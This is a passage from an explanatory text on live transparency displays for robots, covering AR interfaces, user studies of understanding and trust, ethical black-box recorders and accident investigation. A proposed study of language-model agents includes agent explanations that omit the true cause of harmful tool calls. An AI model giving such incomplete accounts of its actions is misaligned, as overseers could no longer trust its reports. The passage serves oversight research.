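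A further version added arrows above the target boxes. Of the players, 65 per cent liked this version best, but it did not make them faster. The arrows pointed to spots above the boxes, so players often set the robot's destination inside a box, and the robot bumped into it. In the group with transparency, the average time rose from 31.8 to 36.0 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

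One drawback of transparency is that it hides the robot's status whenever the robot passes in front of something important. Fronk and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is less suitable for graphics that people have to monitor continuously. A warning that the robot has lost its brakes should stay visible by moving to a clear part of the view, perhaps with a sound.

The opposite problem occurs when a real object should hide a graphic but doesn't. If someone stands between the viewer and the robot, a label drawn across that person's chest seems to belong to them. The headset needs a 3D model of the scene to compute which graphics to hide.

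*RHINO-AR* (Dengler, Graf and colleagues, 2026) puts a virtual copy of RHINO, a tour-guide robot from 1997, in the museum hall in Bonn where the original worked. Visitors kept walking through the scene, so the team chose software that builds a less accurate model of the room but updates it quickly enough to account for people who are standing or moving slowly.

### Showing what the robot can see

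People often assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. Humans have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, but the camera on Pepper, a humanoid robot, covers only 54.4 degrees. A person may therefore ask Pepper for a cup that is outside its view.

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to show this limit on a HoloLens 2. Forty-one people from the researchers' university built a model aeroplane and guessed whether Pepper could see each part or tool they needed. They made one guess with no indicator, one with each of the first two designs, and one with either the third or the fourth.

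| Design | Correct guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s |

Blocks on the table did best, probably because they show the limit where people need it. But their lead over the panels could be due to chance. About 20 people tried each of these two designs, and four guessed wrong with the panels compared with one with the blocks (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.34). Both designs also came after the others, so practice may have helped, although participants never learned whether their guesses were right.

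People were about as confident without an indicator as with one. Without one, a third of them guessed wrongly and had no reason to ask for help. If an AR display appeared only on request, many of the people who need it would therefore not see it.

The panels marked what Pepper could not see, but people who misjudged them had often taken them for beams of light from its eyes and thought the robot could see the tools behind them. The HoloLens 2 made this mistake more likely. It adds light to a transparent lens, so it can't darken or hide a real object, and the tools showed through the panels and looked highlighted. A Quest 3 or a phone shows a camera image instead and can draw over anything in it.

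The HoloLens 2 also has a narrow field of view. Its 43 degrees cover a width of only 79 cm at a distance of one metre, and the table was 182 cm wide. Wang and colleagues seated people about 3.3 metres from the robot, where the field of view covers 2.6 metres, and asked them to move along the table to check the view from several positions. Someone working right beside a robot would see only part of the display at a time.

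### How much to draw

An AR display has to leave out even more than a laptop screen, because everything it draws covers part of the scene. To reduce clutter, Dengler and colleagues' RHINO-AR draws only the points where the laser scanner's beams hit something and a single rotating beam, whereas an earlier virtual-reality version drew every beam. The simpler drawing also makes it easier to see how the scanner works. In a separate mode, the headset darkens the room and leaves visible only what the laser has detected, which shows visitors how little of the room the robot perceives.

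Tornberg and colleagues let operators switch between five levels of virtual content, from the plain room to a fully virtual scene. Ten people wore a Quest 3 headset and remotely controlled a one-armed robot as it carried a coffee cup and a sandwich between three tables. At the AR level, the headset left out anything the operator could already see directly. The next level added the robot's camera image, laser readings and collision map.

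Each person worked for ten minutes with free switching and for ten minutes at each of three fixed levels. With free switching, they spent an average of 498 of the 600 seconds in the simple AR view and grasped an average of 3.6 objects, compared with 3.3 in AR alone, 2.4 in a mostly virtual scene and 2.2 in a fully virtual one. The only statistically significant pairwise difference was between free switching and the fully virtual scene.

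Tornberg and colleagues conclude that changing the level during a task improves the results. The evidence for this is weak, because people who could switch mostly stayed in AR and did about as well as people who had only AR. The study supports the AR view more strongly, since people found it significantly less mentally demanding than either of the more virtual scenes. For an operator who can see the robot, the simple AR view is a good default, with a button to show the sensor data.

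Even a simple display can distract people. Someone who holds up a phone to read R5's plan is looking at a small picture of the floor and may trip over the robot or a cable. People should be able to read a public display at a glance from a few steps away, so that they don't have to walk while reading it.

### Why most displays leave out the reason

Most AR systems for robots show where the robot will go, what it senses or how far it can reach, possibly because this information already corresponds to places in the room. A path can be drawn on the floor, and a laser reading can be drawn on the object that reflected the beam. But a robot's reason for acting often doesn't correspond to any place, such as when R5 goes to sleep because the priority of Sleep has been climbing for several minutes.

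ABOD3-AR is one of the few augmented reality displays that show which goal the robot is acting on. When R5 backs away from a chair, it highlights Emergency Avoid in the list of drives, whereas a display of the robot's path could show only that it was reversing. ABOD3-AR leaves out part of the reason, because the server filters out low-level events such as sensor readings. A better display might also light up the corner of the robot whose sensor released the drive. It should not mark the obstacle, because R5's corner sensors can't identify it.

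ARTOO-DARTU shows some reasons for a change in the robot's state. In the study, the robot ignored commands for 15 seconds at four points in each game, and an icon and a message explained the problem. But some messages are less informative than they could be. When the battery falls to 75 per cent, for example, the thought bubble reads "I'm a little tired!" An operator would learn more if it showed the percentage and whether the robot was about to recharge.

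*Explainable OOHRI* describes a system that shows why a robot cannot do something. The user wears a Quest 3 and moves a virtual copy of an object to where the robot should put the real one. The system checks whether the object is within the robot's reach, fits in the gripper and is light enough to lift. If a check fails, the copy turns red and a tag gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach". The user can then ask for an alternative or remove the obstacle.

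These tags show the results of the checks accurately, but the checks may use wrong data. An AI model estimates each object's size and weight from pictures, and Wang, Kari and Abtahi found that it can misjudge the weight of an opaque bottle. The system might then report that a nearly empty bottle is too heavy. An action that passes the checks can also fail, and a real robot completed only 16 of 20 pick-and-place trials.

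In the user study, 14 people gave instructions to virtual robots, and all agreed that the display helped them understand the robots' limits. However, the participants chose the actions and the system only checked them. A robot that chooses its own actions, as R5 does, also has to show why it picked one action over another.

A similar display can work on a screen for a software agent, which has no body to label. If a language-model agent is about to click a button on a web page, the display can outline the button and show the query and response that led to this choice. The outline can also be misplaced. If an advertisement loads and pushes the page down, the outline may end up around "Delete" when the agent has chosen "Save".

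### When the graphic arrives late

Every report takes time to travel from the robot through the server to the phone or headset, which then has to draw it. Suppose the total delay is 200 milliseconds and the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second. If a headset places its graphics at the robot's last reported position, they trail the robot by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 metres.

ABOD3-AR largely avoids this error because it finds the robot in the camera picture. But the drive it shows may still be 200 milliseconds out of date. An outdated drive is harder to notice than a label that lags behind the robot, because the label is still in the right place.

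A headset can compensate for the delay by drawing the robot where it should be by now, based on its last reported speed. This works while the robot drives steadily. If the robot suddenly reverses at the same speed, then 200 milliseconds later it is 10 cm behind the turning point, while the headset draws it 10 cm ahead. The error is 20 cm, twice as large as without the correction, and it occurs just as the robot is avoiding something.

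Delays also vary. Wang, Kari and Abtahi measured an average delay of 0.23 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, so a fixed correction would often be wrong. Each report therefore needs a time stamp, and the headset and robot need synchronised clocks.

ARTOO-DARTU takes 346 milliseconds on average to detect that a graphic is blocking a label and make the graphic transparent. Fronk and colleagues found that the label usually becomes visible again once the graphic has moved 20 cm. A robot driving faster than about 0.6 metres per second covers that distance before the system reacts, so the graphic may turn transparent only after it has stopped blocking the label.

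The shortest decisions may be over before the display shows them. If Emergency Avoid runs for 150 milliseconds and the display is 200 milliseconds late, the drive lights up 50 milliseconds after it has ended. The fading light still lets a viewer find out why the robot jerked backwards, but it comes too late to warn a person standing behind the robot.

Display delay matters less for a planned path, because the path covers the next few seconds. A reactive plan doesn't list future actions, but the display can show how close each drive is to being released. If a corner sensor reads 560 and Emergency Avoid starts at 600, the display could make that drive glow faintly before it runs. This would give some warning when R5 approached a wall slowly, but none if someone suddenly put a foot in front of it.

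## Testing whether people understand the agent better

A live view can work as its designer intended and still leave people with the wrong idea of the robot. Researchers therefore have to test viewers' understanding as well as the display, usually by comparing people who saw the display with people who didn't. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### What to measure

*Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) distinguishes a functional mental model, which covers what a robot does, from a structural one, which covers how it works. A visitor who says that R5 looks for people has a good functional model. One who adds that it looks for body heat also has part of a structural model. Most bystanders need only a functional model, but a developer needs both.

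| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mental model | Explain in their own words what the robot is doing and why | Scores depend on the marker, and people can copy words from the display |
| Prediction | Watch a clip that stops, then choose the robot's next action | Some actions are easy to guess without knowing the reason |
| Confidence | State how sure they are of each answer | Means little unless compared with accuracy |
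| Trust | Rate their trust, or say whether they would have the robot at home | High trust in an unreliable robot is a mistake |
| Trust that matches reliability | Decide when to rely on a robot that is sometimes wrong | The robot has to make errors, and the researchers have to know how often |

Suppose someone makes 20 predictions, is 80 per cent sure of each, and gets 12 right. Their accuracy is 60 per cent, so they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. If a display raises their accuracy to 65 per cent and their confidence to 95 per cent, their predictions improve but their overconfidence grows to 30 points.

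The right amount of trust depends on the robot. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot that checked 24 locations for threats. Some versions of the robot were always right, while others had a faulty camera, reported some dangerous places as safe, and were right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers recorded how often people followed the robot's advice and how often they decided correctly.

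Both figures are necessary. If there are only two choices, someone who always follows the faulty robot is right 80 per cent of the time, while someone who rejects a random fifth of its advice is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To do better than 80 per cent, a person has to know which advice to reject. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions.

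*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) also measured trust through people's decisions about whether to use a robot's learned policy and when to take control from it. People who had seen how the robot acted in situations it treated as critical developed more appropriate trust than people who had simply watched it for a while.

Many studies rely on ratings instead. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), the "mental model" score measured how far people agreed with a statement. In LeMasurier (2024), people rated robots' predictions of a failure as more understandable than explanations given afterwards. *Exposing the Brain of a Robot*, a student thesis, found that a graphical display scored higher for understandability than plain text. Such ratings are useful because people may ignore a display they find confusing. But someone can report that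 they understand R5 perfectly while wrongly believing that it takes photographs.

People may not notice changes in their own trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), participants supervised a robot while doing a second task. Explanations affected their trust at first, but the effect faded over several trials. These changes did not show up in participants' survey answers.

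Liking is an even poorer guide to understanding. People liked Wortham's robot more in its bee-like cover, although it behaved almost identically without it.

### The two R5 experiments

Wortham and colleagues tested whether ABOD3 helps people who have never encountered R5. In the first experiment, they divided 45 people into two groups with a similar mix of backgrounds, prioritizing equal numbers of programmers and a balance of men and women. One group of 22 people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher in the robot's pen. The other 23 watched the same video with ABOD3's display added.

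The second experiment ran for three days at At-Bristol, a science centre. R5 drove around a pen containing objects such as a rubber duck and a bucket, with a large monitor at the front. The researchers turned ABOD3 on for some periods and off for others. Visitors watched for at least three minutes before receiving a paper questionnaire. Of the 55 adults in the results, 27 saw the display and 28 did not.

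In both questionnaires, people said whether they thought the robot was thinking, how intelligent it was, how they felt about it, whether they would want it at home and whether they understood its objective. They also answered four questions in their own words: what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored it 0 if it was inaccurate or missing, 1 if partly accurate and 2 if accurate.

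| | Video only | Video with ABOD3 | Face to face only | Face to face with ABOD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 1.42 | 2.08 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Said they understood the objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average intelligence rating (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

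The gain in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance in either experiment (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 face to face). To express its size, we can divide the difference between the averages by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₂ − M₁) / √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here M is a group's average score, s its standard deviation and n its size. This gives effect sizes of 1.53/1.79 = 0.86 for the video and 1.63/1.78 = 0.92 face to face. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the display would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 73 or 74 per cent of the time. These effects are large, but the groups were small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.25 to 1.5 for the video and from about 0.35 to 1.5 face to face.

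The scores also varied more among people who saw ABOD3, so the display may have helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

People's own judgements of whether they understood the robot did not reliably match their accuracy. In the video experiment, 68 per cent of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, but their average accuracy score was less than a third of the maximum. ABOD3 nearly doubled that score but barely changed the share who said they understood. Face to face, accuracy rose by a similar amount, and the share who said they understood rose from 50 to 89 per cent. Asking people only whether they understood would have missed the display's effect on video.

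The visitors at At-Bristol were not randomly assigned. Those who saw ABOD3 were on average eight years younger than the others, and nine of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five of the others. These differences could have raised their scores, but they probably do not explain most of the gain, since it was about as large in the video experiment, where the researchers had matched the groups.

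In the video experiment, the researchers excluded the question "Why does the robot stop?" because viewers could take it to mean either the robot's brief stops to scan or its longer sleeps. This left a maximum score of 6. At the science centre, they asked why R5 stopped "when all its lights go out" and counted the answers. Four questions should give a maximum of 8, but the published scale still ends at 6. On a scale of 8, the display group's average would be 44 per cent instead of 59 per cent. The comparison between the groups is equally valid on either scale.

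### Did the labels supply the answers?

Even with ABOD3, people earned little more than half the available marks. Wortham and colleagues quote several wrong guesses from participants with scientific or technical degrees. One thought R5 was "finding certain colours", and others thought it was interested in a picture in the room. The researchers suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from whatever they see around the robot.

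People may have copied some of the correct answers from the screen. The labels were readable, and one was "Detect Human". Someone who copied it could earn full marks for describing R5's task without working out anything from the display. If three-quarters of the people who saw ABOD3 had gained two marks on one question by copying, their average would have risen by 1.5, almost the entire gain. At the science centre, people could also keep watching while they wrote their answers.

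An answer copied from the display still has some value, because part of the display's purpose is to tell people what the robot is doing. But a sign that reads "This robot looks for people" might produce the same answer. To show that the live display adds something, researchers would have to compare it with a printed list of the same labels.

Labels don't always help, either. ABOD3 highlighted Sleep every time R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person who watched the video with ABOD3 gave sleep as the reason it stopped. The ambiguous question partly explains this, but some viewers may also have failed to connect the highlighted word with the robot's behaviour.

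Having only one marker adds some uncertainty. The marker did not know which group each person was in, but an answer containing "roam" or "emergency avoid" would have been a strong clue to the group. A second marker would have shown whether the scores depended on one person's judgement. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If both markers gave 40 per cent of answers a 0, 30 per cent a 1 and 30 per cent a 2, they would agree on 34 per cent by chance. Agreement on 80 per cent would then give a kappa of 0.70, which researchers usually consider good.

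### The study of ABOD3-AR

In 2019 Rotsidis and colleagues tested the phone app on 45 people at an arts centre. Participants watched R5 in a small pen for at least three minutes, with or without the app. The main hypothesis was that the app would give people more accurate mental models.

The participants filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of 1-to-5 scales on which people rate a robot between two opposite words. They also answered some yes-or-no questions and described in their own words what R5 was doing.

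| Rating | Group 1 (23 people) | Group 2 (22 people) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (1) to alive (5) | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| Stagnant (1) to lively (5) | 3.30 | 4.14 | 0.02 |
| Unfriendly (1) to friendly (5) | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.041 |
| Unintelligent (1) to intelligent (5) | 3.17 | 3.14 | 0.922 |

In the paper's method section, Group 1 had the app, but in the discussion and the caption of the ratings table, Group 2 had it. If the method section were right, the app would have made R5 seem less alive, lively and friendly.

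The error is probably in the method section. People in Group 2 wrote that R5 was "trying to detect humans" or "roaming", which closely matches the app's labels. According to the discussion, some people without the app called the robot "he", and these people were in Group 1. Readers should not have to infer this from the quotations, though, and only the original data could settle it.

The results for "alive" and "lively" also contain errors. The printed test statistic for "alive" is −0.692, which would give a p-value of about 0.5. Recalculating from the averages gives 2.69 and a p-value of 0.01, so the printed statistic is probably missing a digit. For "lively", the printed statistic of −3.371 gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is stronger evidence than the reported 0.02.

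Rotsidis and colleagues report 11 ratings and three yes-or-no questions. If the app had no effect and the 14 tests were independent, there would be a 51 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/14, or about 0.004, and only the result for "lively" falls below it. That result makes sense because the app shows R5 making decisions even when it stands still. However, the rating measures how the robot seemed to people, not whether they understood it.

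The result on trust has attracted more interest, but it is weaker. Seventeen of 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like R5 at home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. An ordinary chi-squared test gives p = 0.038. This test approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve, so some statisticians apply a continuity correction to small samples. With that correction, the p-value rises to 0.085. Fisher's exact test gives 0.082.

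The correction is cautious, and some statisticians would not use it here. But if one person in the app group had answered "no" instead of "yes", even the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.09. Five of the 45 participants didn't answer the question. If the true shares are 55 and 85 per cent, researchers would need about 36 people in each group to detect the difference four times out of five.

Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that people with the app trusted R5 more because they could see that it had no recording equipment. One quotation from Group 2, "Occasionally taking pictures," counts against this. The same quotation is also listed under Group 1, so one of the two listings may be a copying error.

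The two groups showed no sign of a difference in how safe they felt. The text reports a question about putting a hand in front of the robot, but the table of answers lists a question about whether the robot was performing as it should. Nearly everyone in both groups answered "yes".

The study never tested its main hypothesis. Rotsidis and colleagues quote seven randomly chosen descriptions of R5 from each group and conclude that the app produced "a significantly better understanding", but they did not score the answers. The quotations from Group 2 look somewhat better. The researchers could have tested the hypothesis by having two markers score the answers they already had, using the 2017 method.

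### Explaining a learned policy in virtual reality

A learned policy has no drives to highlight. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested one substitute for highlighting drives, using a simulated robot that had learned to travel to a goal while avoiding obstacles. A neural network set the robot's speed and turning from 15 distance readings and the goal's position.

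The researchers calculated how much a small change in each distance reading would change the robot's speed. They ignored the sign of each result, rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, and assigned them to the objects that the laser beams hit. In a virtual-reality headset, objects that were more important by this measure had thicker white outlines.

Each of 24 people tried four versions of the display, which showed outlines, the robot's laser beams, both or neither. Each version had 12 scenes. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed visible for one more second. Participants then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. Each person tried the versions in a different order, so practice should not have favoured any version.

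De Heuvel and colleagues compared each ranking with the calculated scores using Kendall's tau. Five objects form ten pairs. If a person puts C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, and there are no ties, tau is (C − D)/10. The average tau was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them (p < 0.001), which corresponds to about 7.6 correct pairs instead of 7.1.

The improvement is reliable but small, and the test is partly circular. The same scores determined both the correct ranking and the thickness of the outlines, so a person could do well just by remembering which outlines were thick. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do next. The many wrong answers are more surprising, because the outlines showed people the correct ranking, though some differed too little in thickness to tell apart.

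The scores explain the robot's speed but not its turning. Rescaling also hides how much the objects matter overall, since raw scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 become 0, 0.5 and 1, just as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 do. An obstacle that hardly affects the robot could therefore get the thickest outline.

People can feel that they understand a robot better without doing better on a test. In the questionnaire, participants rated their ability to perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour at 4.6 out of 7 with no display and 5.5 with the laser beams alone. But the beams had no significant effect on the rankings, the only objective test (p = 0.66). The beams may have helped in a way that the rankings did not measure. Neither type of display significantly changed participants' answers about trust.

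### Live displays against text summaries

De Heuvel and colleagues chose a continuous display partly because of an earlier experiment, reported in *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019). In it, 150 people watched videos of a robot opening medicine bottles, some with safety caps. Each person saw one success and one failure.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. The first saw only the videos. The second also saw a live diagram of the robot's planned steps, the third saw a live picture of the forces on its gripper, and the fourth saw both. The fifth read a short text at the end of each video about why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

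| Explanation | Average trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live diagram of steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live picture of forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Edmonds and colleagues emphasise that live displays increased trust more than the text did. The predictions are better evidence of understanding, but their advantage over text is uncertain. Predictions were 5 percentage points better with the combined display than with the text, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. Both live displays that included the diagram led to clearly better predictions than no explanation, even after a strict correction for the ten possible comparisons between groups. None of the differences in trust is statistically significant after that correction.

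The text group's results also show why trust and understanding need separate measures. Its members predicted the robot's actions better than people who got no explanation, but trusted it slightly less. Predicting a robot accurately does not always mean trusting it, since a person can also predict that it will fail. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust a machine more if they can predict it.

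The experiment supports showing non-specialists steps instead of raw forces. It also tested people's predictions after the displays were gone, which showed that they had learned something they could use later. The R5 experiments did not include such a test.

### Later evidence, and the risk of overtrust

Wortham later repeated his tests with larger international samples recruited online. According to his thesis, visual and spoken reports again significantly improved the accuracy of people's mental models. The repeated result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the same researcher designed the robot, the display and the questions.

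*Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study of a display that showed people Pepper's goals. The preliminary results suggest that people who saw the goals may have attributed more agency to the robot. The study looked at people's impressions of Pepper, so it did not test whether the gain in understanding replicates. In the video experiment, people who saw ABOD3 were more likely to say R5 was thinking, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.050), and neither the face-to-face experiment nor the test of the phone app found a significant difference.

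Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. A display could reduce it by exposing the system's limits, or increase it by making the system look careful and competent. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) reports that transparency increased people's trust in a robot teammate. The outcome of the task affected trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot was transparent.

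The medicine-bottle experiment is a similar reason for caution. Everyone saw the robot succeed once and fail once, but people who saw both live displays rated it 11 points higher than people who saw neither. The higher rating may be justified if the displays showed that the robot had a sensible plan. It may also be overtrust, because the displays did not make the robot any better at opening bottles.

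More direct evidence comes from software that gives advice. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In another 2021 study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a model calculated apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to process. Both studies show that explaining how a system reaches its output can make errors harder to catch, though neither involved a live view of a robot.

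None of the R5 experiments measured overtrust, because people never had to decide whether to rely on the robot. When R5 mistakes a dog for a person, some viewers may notice the error, and others may believe the highlighted "Detect Human". An experiment has to include such errors to find out which reaction is more common.

### A test that a reader could run

The following test checks whether a live display of R5's drives is better than a printed list of them, and whether it causes overtrust.

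1. Recruit 216 people who have never seen R5 and assign them at random to three groups of 72. One group sees only the robot, one also gets a printed list of the six drives with a short description of each, and one sees the live display with the same labels and descriptions.
2. Show everyone the same five-minute recording, then take away the list and the display.
3. Ask what the robot's task is, why its lights flash and why it sometimes goes dark. Before marking, have an assistant replace any words copied from the labels with neutral ones. Two people who don't know the groups then score each answer from 0 to 2.
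4. Show 20 clips from new runs, each of which stops just before R5 changes its behaviour. Participants choose the next action from five plain descriptions, such as "backs away and turns", and state their confidence from 0 to 100. If each description is correct in four clips, guessing gives 20 per cent.
5. Return the list and the display to the groups that had them. Show ten clips in which R5 reports a person, including three in which it has detected a dog. Participants decide each time whether to send a rescuer.
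6. Ask about trust and liking last, so that these questions can't influence the other answers.

The main result should be the difference in correct predictions between the live display and the printed list. Choosing it in advance prevents the researchers from picking whichever of many results looks best. The number of people required in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. An effect as large as the one in the R5 video experiment (d = 0.86) would need only about 22 people per group. But the printed list will probably help too, so the difference is likely to be smaller. For d = 0.5 the formula gives 63, or 64 after a small correction. Recruiting 72 allows for about a tenth of the participants dropping out.

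The clips with dogs test whether people trust R5 too much. If people with the live display send a rescuer to more of the dogs than people without it, the display is causing overtrust, even if their predictions have improved. The designer could then put the camera image beside the report and repeat the test. If the live display and the printed list give similar results on every measure, the list is better for visitors because it is cheaper and cannot lag or fail.

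For a language-model agent, recorded runs that stop before a tool call replace the clips. Participants choose the most likely next call, then decide whether to approve the real one. Some of the real calls should be harmful, and some of the agent's written explanations should leave out the true cause. Developers are harder to recruit than museum visitors, so each participant can use both the live view and a plain log, on different runs and in a random order. If participants' scores with the two tools correlate at 0.5, about 34 people in total are enough to detect an effect of the same size.

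## Investigating an accident from the agent's records

A live view helps an investigator only if its data was saved. Often nobody was watching the display when the accident happened. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an elderly woman whose care robot should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about. Her family want to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm, but they depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out, and the manufacturer may not have the tools to investigate.

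### Three questions, and no verdict on blame

Accident investigators in aviation, railways and healthcare ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They usually find several causes. In a widely used model, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. The care robot's fall detector may have missed the fall, its phone link may have been down, and the alarm may have gone untested since installation. Fixing any one of these faults might have brought help sooner.

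Investigators normally keep accident investigations separate from efforts to punish people or settle claims. Winfield and colleagues give the example of aviation, where information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety. In the United States, the law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so courts must decide liability from other evidence. The separation encourages witnesses to speak openly. It matters for robots too, because an engineer who expects a log to be used against them has a reason to record less.

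Investigators can also learn from events that hurt nobody. Winfield and colleagues report that England's National Health Service records over two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. For each of these, there are about 39 less harmful incidents. A robot's trace makes such incidents easier to find. For example, R5's owner could search the logs for every time R5 reversed while its heat sensor was responding, since it could have hit someone each time.

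### What an ethical black box records

In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an ethical black box, a data recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It logs timestamped sensor readings, motor commands and internal states. R5's trace already contains much of this. An investigator would also need the plan in force, the software version, the battery level and a record of any break in the network link.

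The box should record often enough to capture the shortest event that matters. One reading a minute is enough for a room's temperature, but R5 can start and finish an avoidance manoeuvre within a second. The box should record every change of drive when it happens and sample the sensors at least once per plan cycle.

Storage is rarely a reason to record less. A 32 GB memory card would hold about 185 days of R5's trace at the 7.2 MB an hour estimated earlier for full reporting. Video at two megabits a second would fill the same card in a day and a half. A sensible design therefore keeps the trace for months and continually overwrites the video, except for the minutes around a collision or an emergency stop.

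The records also have to survive the accident. R5 sends its reports to a laptop, so a WiFi fault could leave the most important minute unrecorded. Saving a second copy to a memory card on the robot would prevent that, and the laptop copy would remain if the robot were damaged. The agent should not be able to change either copy.

The owner, the manufacturer and an official investigator may all have good reasons to read the log, but they need different levels of access. The manufacturer might need only the records of motor faults, while an investigator needs everything from the hour before an accident. The full log could be encrypted so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the owner and one by an independent body. The manufacturer then couldn't read the log alone. However, an owner could block an investigation by refusing to use their key, so the independent body might need a spare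 copy of it for serious accidents.

### What IEEE 7001 and the EU AI Act ask for

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from a professional body for engineers, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, so a robot may score well for one group and badly for another. The scale for investigators broadly runs from no usable record to a recorder that captures the system's inputs, outputs and decisions, and the reasons for those decisions.

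The standard does not decide which level a particular robot needs. A hospital buying a care robot could require level 4 for investigators in the contract, then assess the finished robot against that requirement. A plan like R5's makes the higher levels fairly easy to reach, because the reason for a decision is a releaser that the planner has just checked. For a learned policy, the recorder can store only an estimate of the reason.

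The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or for deciding who gets credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Authorities can request the logs from the supplier.

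These logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For other systems, it does not specify a sampling rate or which internal states to record. A company could therefore keep a log for six months and still be unable to explain an accident that lasted half a second. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not cover many internal tests of language-model agents.

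Another provision requires a supplier to investigate after a serious incident. To protect evidence, the supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Otherwise, a well-meaning engineer who installs an update the morning after an accident could destroy the version that caused it.

### The exoskeleton accident in Bristol

In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out an accident with a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps its user lift things. Two more volunteers, one an expert in accident investigation, then investigated it without having seen the script. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the investigators' findings.

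In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse. He argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls during a scuffle and accuses Paul of pushing him. Paul denies it. He continues working alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands.

The exoskeleton's ethical black box recorded 12 values once a second. Six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The other six were readings from sensors on the arm muscles and the resulting decisions to move the elbows. However, a fault on the day kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

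The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the second accident. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected the power on purpose. Winfield and colleagues call the evidence unambiguous, but a fault in the black box could also produce a row of zeros, so they recommend adding a "heartbeat" to the log, a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working. Paul's statement that the exoskeleton had stopped responding made a power cut more likely, as did the stiff frame, which prevented the paramedic from moving his arm.

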